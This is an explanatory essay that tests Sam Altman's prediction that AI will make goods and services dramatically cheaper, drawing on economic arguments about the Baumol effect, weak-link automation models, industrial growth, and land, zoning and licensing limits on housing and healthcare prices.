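# Will AI make everything cheap? Sam Altman's "Moore's Law for Everything" and the economic objections

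## What did Altman claim, and what has he said since?

In his essay "Moore's Law for Everything", published on 16 March 2021, Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, predicted that AI would do more and more of the work people now do, that many kinds of labor would become nearly free, and that most goods and services would become steadily and dramatically cheaper. This prediction about prices, the deflation thesis, was half of the essay. The other half proposed an American Equity Fund, which would tax large companies and private land and pay every adult citizen. Few economists have responded to the essay by name, but economists have argued for decades about why some services get more expensive while manufactured goods get cheaper, and about who gains when machines do work that people used to be paid for.

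The title refers to Moore's law, from the chip industry. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, as The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* recounts. Transistor counts have kept to roughly that pace for more than fifty years, according to Our World in Data. Moore's law is strictly about these counts, but Altman used a version about price, in which chips, for decades, became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. This means the price of a fixed amount of computing halved in that time, and Altman asked what would happen if other prices did the same.

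### The chain of premises

Altman argues that software that can think and learn will do a growing share of human work. Once AI is powerful enough to join the workforce, he says, the price of many kinds of labor will fall toward zero. Because labor is "the driving cost at many levels of the supply chain", he concludes that AI will lower the cost of goods and services.

The third step needs the most explaining, because the wages a company pays its own staff are often a modest part of its costs. A carmaker spends heavily on steel, parts and freight. But the steelmaker and the haulier pay wages too, and so do the firms that built the furnace and the truck. Economists can add all of this up as embodied labor, which is all the human work in a good, including the work in its materials, machines and transport. Altman illustrated the idea with a house built by robots that other robots had made. The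 research group RethinkX gives the fullest statement of the premise in *Why will all products and services get cheaper, not just some?* (2026), which follows labor through extraction, refining, manufacture, transport, stocking and sale, and then into the machines, energy and buildings behind each stage. It concludes that the cost of everything falls. Altman was more careful in 2021, when he wrote of many kinds of labor and many levels of the supply chain, rather than all of them. BasisPoint Insight's *When the Future Costs Minus 2%* (2025) comments on his views on interest rates, which are discussed below.

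Altman argued that the price of labor will fall toward zero and that goods will get cheaper, but he nowhere wrote that goods would be free. In a sentence that begins with "Imagine", he asked readers to picture a world where for decades everything, including housing, education, food and clothing, "became half as expensive every two years". He gave no starting date, but he added that technology can deliver such a world and in some cases already has. The fairest reading is that he firmly predicted that prices would fall and hoped they would fall at that pace. Evidence that they are falling more slowly would therefore not refute his prediction that they will fall.

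### What halving every two years means

If a price starts at P and halves every two years, it is P × 2^(−t/2) after t years, a fall of about 29% a year. It drops to 1/32 of the original after ten years and 1/1,024 after twenty. A house that costs $400,000 today would cost $12,500 after ten years and about $390 after twenty.

Small changes in the halving time make a large difference to prices over time. In a later post, Altman described Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months. Moore disowned that figure and attributed it to his Intel colleague Dave House, who was talking about computer performance. A price that halves every 18 months falls by 37% a year, to about 1/100 after ten years and 1/10,000 after twenty. But a price that falls by 3% a year takes about 23 years to halve, and few people would call that dramatic.

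### Cheaper compared with what?

Prices can fall in three senses. A good's relative price is its price compared with the prices of other goods. Its time price is the number of hours someone must work, at a given wage, to buy it. The price level is the average of all money prices, and economists call a fall in that average deflation.

Central banks try to steer the price level, and the US Federal Reserve aims for inflation of 2% a year. When average prices rise too slowly, a central bank can cut interest rates so that households and firms borrow and spend more, which pushes up money prices and wages generally. The extra spending doesn't change how long a haircut takes or how easily a program can be copied, so it doesn't change the ratio between their prices, which depends on technology.

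Suppose a household buys only software and haircuts, in equal amounts, and AI halves the cost of the software:

| | Before | After, with no response | After, with 2% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | $100 | $50 | $68 |
| Haircuts | $100 | $100 | $136 |
| Both together | $200 | $150 | $204 |
| Hourly wage | $25 | $25 | $34 |
| Price of software relative to haircuts | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hours of work to buy the software | 4 | 2 | 2 |

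The central bank has turned a 25% fall in the price level into a 2% rise, and the software's price is still as low as before when measured in haircuts or hours of work. The last row depends on wages rising along with prices. If the worker's wage halved instead, buying the software would again take four hours of work. A central bank's power is also limited. It cannot push interest rates far below zero, and Japan's central bank spent many years short of its inflation goal.

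If the price of everything halved at the same pace, relative prices would not change. The fall could show up only in the price level, which the central bank would resist, or in time prices. With inflation at 2%, hourly money wages would have to grow by about 44% a year for time prices to halve every two years. Yet the second step of Altman's argument is that the price of many kinds of labor falls toward zero, which is hard to reconcile with falling time prices for people who live by selling that labor.

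### The claim in 2025 and 2026

Altman narrowed the thesis in February 2025. In *Three Observations*, a post on the economics of AI, he wrote that the price of many goods would eventually fall dramatically, because the costs of intelligence and energy now constrain so much. But he said the prices of luxury goods and "a few inherently limited resources like land" might rise even more dramatically. He also expected some industries to change very little. Land is part of the cost of housing, which he had listed first in 2021 among the things that might halve in price.

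In the same post, Altman offered evidence for the first part of the chain. He wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, and cited a 150-fold drop in the price per token (the small chunk of text by which AI companies charge) between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. That is far more than the roughly 18-fold drop his rule would give over fifteen months. Both figures concern the price of an input, and customers' bills may not fall if they use more of it. Altman expected lower prices to lead to much more use. By June 2026 he was calling customers' token costs "a huge issue", as Jowi Morales (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits AI token costs are becoming 'a huge issue'*.

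At an OpenAI town hall in January 2026, Altman went back to the bolder wording. He said AI would be "massively deflationary" because of its progress with work done at a computer and because robotics looked likely to follow soon. Victor Tangermann's *Sam Altman Says AI Will Cause Massive Deflation* quotes him as expecting things to get "radically cheaper". As an example, he said that by the end of 2026, $100 to $1,000 of computing would produce a program that had once taken a team a year. Serious Insights' *Intelligence Too Cheap to Meter* records an exception he made at the same event for things that social or government policy blocks, such as building houses in San Francisco. This exception differs from the one for land because it depends on rules that a city can repeal, rather than on the fixed supply of good locations. Altman had also discussed housing and healthcare prices with the economist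 Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

It is harder to tell which kind of falling price Altman has in mind. In March 2025 he told a private Morgan Stanley conference that investors underrated AI's deflationary effect on the world economy. That account is third-hand, since Benzinga's *Sam Altman Warns AI Will Be Deflationary* relays a Business Insider report of a summary by the bank's analysts. The analysts thought he agreed with their own view that productivity gains "would help offset inflation", but theirs is a much weaker claim, because prices could still rise, only more slowly.

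A year later, at a BlackRock infrastructure summit, Altman spoke of a "forever deflationary world" in which GDP might fall, as Nick Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*. On a podcast from the venture-capital firm a16z that aired on 6 December 2026, he again said that AI would be strongly deflationary and that GDP might drop, but that people's real quality of life would rise greatly. The Chinese newswire 新浪财经 (2026) reported the remark the next day.

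GDP measured in current dollars can fall while people get richer. If all prices halve and people buy 50% more of everything, spending drops by a quarter, but GDP adjusted for inflation rises by 50%. So Altman's remark makes most sense as a claim about current-dollar GDP and a falling price level. A central bank would try to prevent that kind of fall, so whether it happens depends on monetary policy as well as technology. US prices fell for most of the last third of the nineteenth century, while the economy grew and the country had no central bank, so Tangermann's objection that such deflation would reverse nearly every economic system in history goes too far.

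Altman has expressed some doubt about what AI would mean for interest rates. In a conversation with the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath in August 2025, he wondered whether rates should be minus 2% or plus 25%, according to BasisPoint Insight. Falling prices would call for very low rates to revive spending, but a rush to build data centers and robots would drive rates up as borrowers competed for funds.

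So far, the building rush's effect on prices is easier to see in the figures than the effect of using AI. The Federal Reserve held rates steady in the week of the January town hall, citing "elevated" inflation. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that demand for AI infrastructure had pushed up the prices of memory chips and batteries, and that Goldman Sachs analysts expected computers and non-Apple smartphones to cost about 10% more that year. Thomas Carroll of the investment bank Stifel noted that the prices of technology goods were rising faster than wages for the first time in 65 years. The time price of electronics, Altman's original model for everything else, was therefore going up. These increases show that building AI can raise prices well before using it lowers them, but they are a poor test of a prediction about decades, since a shortage of memory chips can end when new factories open.

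Altman has also become less sure about timing. In an August 2026 interview with the podcaster David Senra, he said that after GPT-4 appeared in 2023 he had expected the software industry to be shaken up quickly, and that he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, adds that he still copies and pastes text to handle his email and keeps to-do lists by hand, although he has OpenAI's coding agent Codex. On the December podcast he said he could not predict even 2029 with confidence, according to 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026). A fuller translation, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), reports that he also had no strong intuition about how much AI-driven science slows down when it depends on data from the physical world. He now favors a shared limit on how fast and how far AI capabilities advance, which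 would slow the first step of his chain.

### The five-year forecast

In his March 2021 essay, Altman predicted that within five years, computer programs that can think would read legal documents and give medical advice. He was right about their capabilities, since anyone can now give a chatbot a contract to explain or a list of symptoms to interpret. At the BlackRock summit, almost exactly five years after the essay, Altman described entrepreneurs in India who were trying to build "zero person" startups, with AI writing the software, handling the legal work and answering customers.

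That is his own anecdote about people trying, and it is little evidence of how well the legal work turns out. The forecast also didn't cover price. Software that reads contracts lowers the cost of legal help only if clients trust it enough to pay a lawyer for fewer hours, and a chatbot's advice lowers a medical bill only if it replaces or shortens a consultation. The essay's next forecast was that AI would do assembly-line work by 2031.

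## If labor became nearly free, how far would prices fall?

Altman's forecast that AI will do assembly-line work matters more for prices than his forecast that it will read legal documents. If AI did only office work, people would still have to make the materials and machines behind every physical good. Once machines do factory work as well, they can also build more machines. The best argument for the deflation thesis is that this would make the machines themselves cheaper, since much of their cost is also labor.

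### Robots that build robots

Damon Binder (2026), a physicist by training who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, makes the case in detail in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He argues that because nobody can manufacture a worker, there has never been much point in building more machines than people can run. Robots with capable AI would remove that limit. A humanoid robot needs roughly the same kinds of parts as a car, and Binder expects it to cost tens of thousands of dollars at car-industry volumes. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of $30-an-hour labor would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks.

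AI has so far taken over more work in software than in any other field. Binder writes that by August 2026, researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. Robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, but they were still some way from being able to run a steelworks.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts from 2026, estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow. It starts with US input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from every other. It adds the equipment each industry owns and how fast that equipment wears out, and replaces the workers with $30,000 robots and computer servers. It then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together if they reinvest all their output. If factories keep their present hours, output doubles in about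 1.2 years, or 2.1 years if robots and computing cost ten times as much.

These figures assume full automation, today's production methods and no consumption. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. Building the factories and equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves, and burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. With factories running around the clock, switching to nuclear power or to solar panels with batteries lengthens the doubling time from under 11 months to between 16 and 19. Growth would also start slowly, because today's economy makes few of the machine tools that the expansion needs. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the output of electricity and other utilities takes about four years to double after full automation, and about two more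 to double again.

All of these results concern quantities, but Binder also concludes that goods become "exponentially cheap" when machines make everything, including more machines. He expects the prices of physical goods to rise first, though, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, much as demand for data centers pushed up the price of memory chips in 2026.

The fastest-growing economy also makes few things that households buy. Machinery rises from about 1% of output to 17%. Binder notes that the same robots could build homes, cook and clean, but he says that whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters is irrelevant to the growth rate. That question matters a lot for a family's budget, so his argument supports a prediction about manufactured goods much better than one about most goods and services.

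### A cost can disappear only once

Suppose embodied labor makes up 60% of the price of a $100 good. If labor becomes free and nothing else changes, the price falls to $40 and stays there. The price would reach $40 in less than three years at the pace Altman asked readers to imagine.

The 60% is realistic. Leaving taxes and imports aside, every dollar a customer spends becomes income for a worker or an owner. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts workers' share of US private business income at about 58% in 2023. Part of the other 42% pays for replacing machines that workers built earlier, so labor's full share is higher.

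Producers would also change how they make things. With free labor, a manufacturer could have robots sort scrap so that it bought less new metal. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another when their prices change. In the standard model, where σ is constant, the cost of a good is

cost = (a₁p₁^(1−σ) + a₂p₂^(1−σ) + …)^(1/(1−σ))

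Here p is the price of each input and a is its weight. If all prices start at 1, the weights are the inputs' shares of the cost. If inputs that make up a share s of the cost become free and σ is below 1, their terms drop to zero and the sum shrinks from 1 to 1 − s. The price then falls only to (1 − s)^(1/(1−σ)) of its old level.

| Elasticity σ | Lowest price if 60% of cost becomes free | Equal to halving for | Lowest price if 90% becomes free | Equal to halving for |
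|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 40% | 2.6 years | 10% | 6.6 years |
| 0.3 | 27% | 3.8 years | 3.7% | 9.5 years |
| 0.5 | 16% | 5.3 years | 1% | 13.3 years |

If σ is 1 or more there is no floor, because producers can go on replacing the costly inputs without limit.

For the halving to continue past the floor, the rest of the price must keep falling too: energy, ore, land, interest, license fees and profit margins. If even one irreplaceable input that makes up 1% of a good's cost today gets no cheaper, the price cannot fall below a hundredth of its present level. That would be a huge drop, but halving would reach it in only 13 years, and Altman wrote of decades. Binder points out that mining is about 1% of output and concludes that scarcer minerals would hardly slow growth. He may well be right about growth, but that 1% makes up a growing share of the price as everything else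 gets cheaper.

Free labor alone cannot reproduce Moore's law. Chips kept getting cheaper because each generation fitted more transistors onto the same area of silicon, which has little to do with wages. For other goods to follow a similar path, AI would have to find ways to make them with less material and energy every year.

### The Baumol effect

Some work takes as long as it ever did, and progress elsewhere makes it more expensive relative to other things. Suppose an hour of work produces either one shirt or one piano lesson, and each costs $20. New machines then let a worker make ten shirts an hour. If shirts still sell for $20, an hour in the shirt factory brings in $200, and piano teachers will leave for the factory unless lessons pay $200 too. If competition instead cuts the price of a shirt to $2, hourly wages and the price of a lesson stay at $20. Either way, a lesson now costs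 as much as ten shirts instead of one.

Economists call this the Baumol effect, or cost disease, after William Baumol. It raises the price of a lesson relative to a shirt, but the lesson's time price is still one hour of work. Anyone who earns the going wage can buy as many lessons as before, and more shirts.

Helland and Tabarrok (2019), in *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?*, illustrate the effect with Beethoven's String Quartet No. 14, which took four players 40 minutes to perform in both 1826 and 2010. Between those years, production workers' hourly pay rose 23-fold after inflation, so the labor in one performance went from about $3 to about $70.

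The two economists argue that the same thing happened to American schools and hospitals. Spending per pupil rose from $2,311 in 1950 to $12,673 in 2013, in 2015 dollars, while the math scores of 17-year-olds have barely moved since 1978. Most of the increase came from spending on instruction per teacher, which rose 2.6-fold, and from hiring more teachers per pupil. Health spending per person rose almost ninefold between 1960 and 2016. Doctors' real incomes tripled and the number of doctors per person more than doubled, so the cost of doctors per person rose about sixfold.

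Helland and Tabarrok also checked some popular explanations for rising prices. Administration stayed at about 16% of public colleges' spending from 1980 to 2014, and malpractice payments were 0.12% of health spending. Across 139 industries between 1987 and 2016, prices rose most where productivity grew slowly and many workers had degrees. More regulation was not associated with faster price increases.

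How much pay has risen is disputed. In Slate Star Codex's *Followup On The Baumol Effect*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander points out that salaries and benefits took a smaller share of school spending in 2016 than in 1990. He also puts the rise in doctors' pay between 1960 and 2005 at about 60%, based on a chart whose sources he doubts, while Helland and Tabarrok estimate that it had tripled by 2016. The school figures are a problem for the theory in recent decades, but they are less relevant to the 1950s and 1960s, when school costs rose fastest.

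The economist Bryan Caplan accepts Helland and Tabarrok's facts but disputes the cause. Writing on Econlib in June 2019, he blamed government spending, which raised the demand for teachers and doctors, and licensing, which restricted the supply. He doubts that the Baumol effect explains even half of the price rise in education and healthcare. He argues that a rule can push up prices without getting stricter, and gives the example of a 1960 law that caps rents at $500 a month. The cap has no effect while market rents are below $500, but causes a housing shortage once they rise above it. If he is right, comparing price rises with the growth of regulation cannot rule out regulation as a cause.

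A follow-up post on Econlib proposes testing instead whether prices have risen most where government pays the largest share. According to the post, the answer is probably yes because education and healthcare are so large, but these are the two cases already in dispute.

AI that teaches and diagnoses can bring prices down if slow productivity growth is the main reason education and health care are expensive. But if the main reason is rules and subsidies, prices could stay high even if the AI works perfectly.

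Helland and Tabarrok expect the Baumol effect to fade as machines become better substitutes for labor. One of their examples is online courses, which often enroll 25,000 students. Even if only 5–15% finish, that is far more students per teacher than in a university class of 40 or 50. But they distinguish services in which labor is just one input from those, such as massage, in which the customer is buying the worker's time and attention.

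Many services combine work that AI could do with work that people would still do. Suppose $70 of a $100 medical visit pays for diagnosis and paperwork, and $30 pays for a physical examination. If AI does the diagnosis and paperwork for nothing, the price drops to $30. The whole price then pays for human time, and if pay rises 3% a year faster than other prices, the visit will cost $100 again after about 41 years. AI would have cut the price sharply once, but the cost disease would still affect the part that people do. Even then, patients whose own pay kept up would need less than a third as many hours of work to buy the visit as they did before AI.

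### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti model a whole economy this way. Every product requires many tasks, and firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another (σ = 0.3). A task that is hard to automate and hard to do without is a weak link, because it limits output of the whole product however cheap the other tasks become.

Computers are their best evidence that the economy works like this. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as it did in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000. As computing became abundant, its price fell faster than its use grew, so each further improvement applied to a smaller part of the economy.

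If AI took over cognitive work that accounts for a third of GDP and did it with infinite productivity, the model implies that output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)). With s at one third and σ at 0.3, that is an increase of less than a fifth. By the price formula above, goods would become 44% cheaper relative to the earnings of the workers and owners behind the other two thirds of GDP. The price drop is larger than the output gain because most of the benefit to those workers and owners here is a transfer of income that used to go to cognitive workers.

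To see how quickly weak links might give way, Jones and Tonetti fit the model to US data since 1950 and run it forward with two different speeds of progress:

- If machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business overall, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If pay rose at that rate, time prices would take 28 years to halve.
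- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Time prices would then halve in seven or eight years. Income in the model becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

Halving every two years would require growth of about 41% a year, which the faster version reaches only as it nears that explosion. The inputs are also rough, because Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT estimate the share of tasks machines had taken over in each decade. They call this method "heroic" and warn in their draft that the numbers may change. If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, the machines' minimum lead in private business would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1. On the other hand, Altman says the cost of a given level of AI falls tenfold every year,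 which is far faster than anything in either version. His figure covers a single input, while the model uses an average over every automated task, but it is a reason to doubt that the slower version describes the coming decades.

Binder's answer to the weak-links argument is that workers can change tasks. If humans must still do one task in 20, the workers who used to do the other 19 can switch to it, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of labor. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only about 3.6-fold for the same case, because it leaves the amount of work on the remaining task unchanged. The actual gain depends on how many former programmers and drivers can learn to rewire an old house or help a patient with dementia through a confused night, two of Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human for decades. Binder adds that by the time production had grown 20-fold,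 someone would probably have automated the last tasks as well, which is a guess, but a reasonable one if AI keeps improving.

The two sides agree that growth would explode if Altman is right. In Jones and Tonetti's model, this happens once the last weak links, the tasks that still depend on people, are automated. If 3% of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls toward 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. In the slower version of the model, growth would look the same in both cases for the next 75 years.

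### What industry prices show so far

Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, looked for an effect of AI on actual prices. They used data on 61 private industries from 1997 to 2023 from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, where they work. They ranked the industries by businesses' reported AI use in a Census Bureau survey. Then they tested whether prices in the top quarter departed from their earlier pattern in 2022 and 2023, compared with prices in the rest.

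Prices in the AI-heavy industries grew about two percentage points a year more slowly than the comparison implied. Labor's share of costs also fell more in those industries, and labor and materials contributed less to their price increases. One would expect this if AI were replacing some workers and competition were leading firms to pass the savings on to customers.

Highfill and Samuels say they have not shown cause, and there are good reasons for caution. The two years fall in the post-pandemic inflation, when fuel and raw materials became much more expensive, and industries that work mainly with information buy relatively little of either. Nearly half the period came before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. The survey measure covers just 19 broad sectors, so a handful of them account for the result. Highfill and Samuels found similar price effects when they used 2018 data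 to identify the heavy users instead, but that would also happen if early adopters differed from other industries in some way unrelated to AI.

The estimate is also only relative. After 2021, prices in the AI-heavy industries still rose by an average of about 2.3% a year, compared with 5.6% in the others.

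## Why might housing, healthcare and education stay expensive?

Slower price rises in industries that use a lot of AI do little to help a family whose biggest expense is rent. The median American renter spends 31% of income on housing, and the median owner with a mortgage spends 21%, according to *Labor Productivity in Construction* (Potter, 2025). Housing came first on Altman's 2021 list of things that might get cheaper, and he used a house to explain how.

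### The robot-built house

In Altman's example, robots mine and refine the materials on site, run on solar power and build a house "on land you already own". The house then costs little more than the rent of the robots, which is low because other robots built them. Few building plots contain copper or iron ore, so trucks would still have to bring materials in. The bigger problem is that most people who need a home don't own land, and robots can't make more of it where people want to live.

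Land makes up a fairly small part of the price of a new house. *Cost of Constructing a Home-2024* (Lynch, 2025) reports a survey by the National Association of Home Builders, a trade body, in which the finished lot accounted for 13.7% of the price and construction for 64.4%. The rest went to profit, overheads, financing and selling. These figures are rough, because only 41 builders gave usable answers and the lot's share had been 17.8% two years earlier. Brian Potter, who studies construction at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that labor is about half of construction costs. Wages on the building site therefore make up roughly a third of a new home's price.

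Labor's share is larger if it includes the work of making the materials. But Potter doubts that materials can get much cheaper. Lumber, drywall and concrete already come from large, efficient factories, and per pound they are among the cheapest things people make.

Construction work has far more room to improve. Output per hour grew by a factor of only 1.1 between 1947 and 2010, compared with 8.6 in manufacturing. Potter blames this partly on differences between sites and on bulky parts, which are expensive to ship and so keep house factories small. Robots that could adapt to each site as a carpenter does would get around both problems. AI could also help with planning. Vernon points out in *Rapid Construction Techniques* that crews have built a house in three hours, but a team of professionals needed months to prepare for it.

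Land is a larger share of the value of existing homes than of new ones, because buildings wear out and builders tend to put new houses where land is cheap. *The Price of Residential Land for Counties, ZIP codes, and Census Tracts* (Larson, Shui and colleagues, 2019) used millions of appraisals to separate land value from building value. It estimated that land made up about 40% of US home values from 2012 to 2019, ranging from under 8% to over 54% across counties.

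Suppose land is half the price of a home and robots cut the cost of everything else by 90%. A $400,000 home then costs $220,000, a fall of 45%. If the land also doubles in price, the home costs $420,000, or 5% more than before. The result depends heavily on the land share:

| Land share today | Change in home price if land stays the same | Change if land doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (typical new house) | −77% | −63% |
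| 40% (US average) | −54% | −14% |
| 50% | −45% | +5% |
| 70% (some city neighborhoods) | −27% | +43% |

Even the best case in the table is a one-time drop, equal to what halving every two years would achieve in a little over four years. Land prices could well double, since people who save money on other things can bid more for a good location. Larson and colleagues found that land prices rose faster than house prices in large metropolitan areas between 2012 and 2019. Altman himself said in 2025 that land might become dramatically more expensive.

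### The price of permission

City land is expensive partly because people want to live in cities and partly because local governments limit what owners can build. Zoning rules may allow only one house per lot, set a minimum lot size or cap a building's height. A plot with permission to build is then worth much more than the same land without it.

The economist Edward Glaeser separated the value of land from the effect of building limits by measuring how much more buyers pay for a house on a slightly larger lot. In San Francisco around 2000, extra land was worth about $4 a square foot, or some $10,000 for an average lot. The limits on building added about $220,000, more than half the price of the house.

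These limits can stop cheaper construction from lowering prices at all. Suppose a city permits 1,000 new homes a year, buyers will pay $800,000 for each, and building one costs $300,000, including a normal profit. Developers will then bid up to $500,000 for a site. If robots cut the building cost to $30,000 and the city still permits only 1,000 homes, buyers will still pay $800,000, and developers will bid up to $770,000 for a site. Prices fall only if the city lets builders put up more homes.

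American cities differ in roughly this way. In 2018, Glaeser and Joseph Gyourko compared house prices with the cost of producing a modest home, including a normal allowance for land. In Atlanta, where building is easy, prices stayed close to that cost through boom and bust. In San Francisco, the median home sold for about $800,000 but cost about $282,000 to produce.

In *Building Costs and House Prices* (2025), Potter and Syverson found that US house prices have grown over 60% more than building costs since 1975. They also compared up to 178 cities over five-year periods and found that, since 2000, differences in the growth of building costs have explained less than 10% of the differences in the growth of house prices.

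This is good evidence that construction costs don't explain why housing is more expensive in San Francisco than in Houston, but weaker evidence about what a 90% fall in building costs would do. Building costs rose at almost the same rate everywhere, so they could hardly explain why house prices diverged. Since 1950, house prices have risen only 10% to 25% more than building costs, depending on the index, and both have more than doubled relative to prices in the wider economy. Cheap robots could still make a large difference to house prices in cities that allow plenty of building.

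Rules also add to the cost of the building. NAHB's *Home Building Regulatory Cost Burdens Increased 40% from 2021 to 2026* (2026) estimates that regulation costs $131,734 per new house, or 26.4% of the price. Of that, $46,795 is included in the price of the lot. The home builders NAHB represents would profit from lighter rules, and the total doesn't subtract benefits to buyers, such as safer wiring. Labor is only part of the cost of meeting these rules, so free labor would remove only part of that cost.

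Some governments have loosened housing rules. Several US jurisdictions now allow apartment buildings to have one staircase, as is common in Europe, instead of two. Custom Builder's *Signals* describes the ROAD to Housing Act as a new federal law with more than 50 provisions on zoning, approvals and older homes, but says its success depends on whether states and cities adopt them.

Building codes could take a long time to change. Potter counts around 20,000 permitting jurisdictions, and some states still use codes from 2012 or 2015. Supporters of tall timber buildings needed more than a decade to get them into the model code. Many codes also specify how to build rather than how well the building must perform, so a cheaper robotic method might require a change in the law before anyone could use it.

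### Altman's answers on housing

Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, objected in a 2021 interview with Altman, *How Machine Intelligence Will Reshape Wealth And Power*, that housing was primarily a zoning problem. Altman replied that technology was "a necessary, but not sufficient" part of the solution and would face obstacles if the politics went wrong. But he also thought technology could get around bad politics. He said remote work had already let people leave San Francisco for cities where they could build a house quickly and cheaply.

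Moving can save a lot of money. The median lot for a new house built for sale was worth $171,000 in the Pacific states in 2025 and $50,000 in the division that includes Tennessee and Alabama, according to NAHB's *Median Lot Value Stabilizes as Regional Trends Diverge* (2026). But newcomers push up land prices where they settle. Remote work also depends on jobs done at a computer, which Altman expects AI to take over first. People who lose those jobs could still move, but they would no longer have the San Francisco salaries that made moving so attractive.

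By October 2025 Altman was less hopeful about housing. When Tyler Cowen asked him on Conversations with Tyler how long AI would take to make homes cheaper, he said that housing looked "super hard" and that AI had no direct way to fix it soon, though strange indirect effects might still make homes much cheaper. He also bet that food prices would fall, and said he would be very disappointed if they hadn't within a decade. He has kept the prediction for food but, at least in the near term, given it up for housing, the first item on his 2021 list.

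### Is labor what makes these sectors expensive?

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, is one of the few critics to answer the 2021 essay directly. In *Let's tap the brakes on this A.I. hype-train* (2022), he argues that labor is not the driving cost of housing, healthcare or higher education. He blames expensive city homes on zoning, short-term rentals and rich people buying property as an investment. He says tuition kept rising while professors' salaries didn't, and that doctors' pay doesn't explain the cost of American healthcare. He acknowledges that neither he nor Altman has deep expertise in housing or medicine.

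Karpf is largely right about expensive cities. His point about colleges is weaker because it is about why tuition rose, while Altman's argument depends on how much of a college's cost is labor now. Professors' pay can be a large cost even if it never went up, and colleges also employ many people who don't teach. Helland and Tabarrok's figures on doctors, whose pay and numbers both grew a great deal, are also evidence against him. But Karpf's argument can hold even if labor is a large cost, because customers won't benefit from a lower wage bill if a hospital or college can keep its prices high.

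Karpf also doubted the technology. He wrote that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, had so far been useful only as a subject for think pieces, and he expected industries to absorb narrow AI tools over 20 to 30 years. AI spread faster than he expected. Altman said that by October 2025 about 10% of the world's people were using ChatGPT each week, and that programmers' daily work had changed greatly within a year. Karpf's argument about zoning doesn't depend on his forecast, and would hold however capable AI became.

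The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who is on the opposite side of politics and has far more faith in technology, reached a similar conclusion. *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment* (Andreessen, 2023) responds to fears about job losses and doesn't mention Altman. Its chart of inflation-adjusted prices in a dozen sectors shows that prices fell for lightly regulated products such as televisions but rose sharply in education, healthcare and housing. Andreessen argued that licensing, cartels and government control keep new technology out of the expensive sectors, so that AI is "already illegal for most of the economy".

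In *Followup To Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*, Andreessen added that governments subsidize the same products whose supply they restrict. If a college has 1,000 places and far more applicants, and the government gives every student $5,000, the college can raise tuition by up to $5,000 without losing anyone. Mollman (2023) recalls in *Marc Andreessen* that Andreessen made much the same case in 2017 about a slow sector that also included childcare and eldercare.

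If Andreessen is right, falling prices elsewhere will help less than one might hope, because families will spend a shrinking share of their income on televisions and software and a growing share on things AI isn't allowed to make cheaper. He expected regulated sectors to eventually reach 99% of the economy. But his chart can't show that regulation is the cause, because the Baumol effect would produce the same split. "Illegal" is also too strong a word, since the law rarely forbids a doctor or teacher to use AI. More often, it requires a qualified person to remain responsible for the result.

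### Licenses, lawsuits and accreditation

State licensing laws generally let only qualified people diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. A chatbot can tell someone that they probably have a urinary infection, but a licensed person still has to prescribe the antibiotic.

Liability gives hospitals another reason to keep people involved. Klein pointed out that clients pay lawyers partly for protection against being sued, which a cheaper answer from a computer doesn't provide. Altman accepted this and predicted that lawyers would still take responsibility but work 10 or 100 times as efficiently with AI. The same arrangement in medicine would lower costs a lot, provided doctors could safely approve many cases an hour.

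Health insurance weakens the link between cost and price. Patients with good coverage pay only a small part of the bill, so they have little reason to look for a cheaper clinic. A clinic that cuts its costs with AI can keep charging the insurer the agreed fee until the insurer negotiates a lower one. If an insurer has no way to pay for a diagnosis made by software alone, the clinic may also have to bill for a doctor's visit.

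US states differ on how much they let AI do in healthcare. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, though licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which AI from the company Doctronic renews some prescriptions for long-term conditions without a doctor approving each one. Renewals are among the simplest decisions in medicine, but the trial shows that regulators will not always keep AI out.

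Some of the resistance to AI comes from people's preferences rather than the law. Altman told Cowen that people trust other people more than AI, even when they shouldn't, and that patients may want a human doctor when the AI doctor is better.

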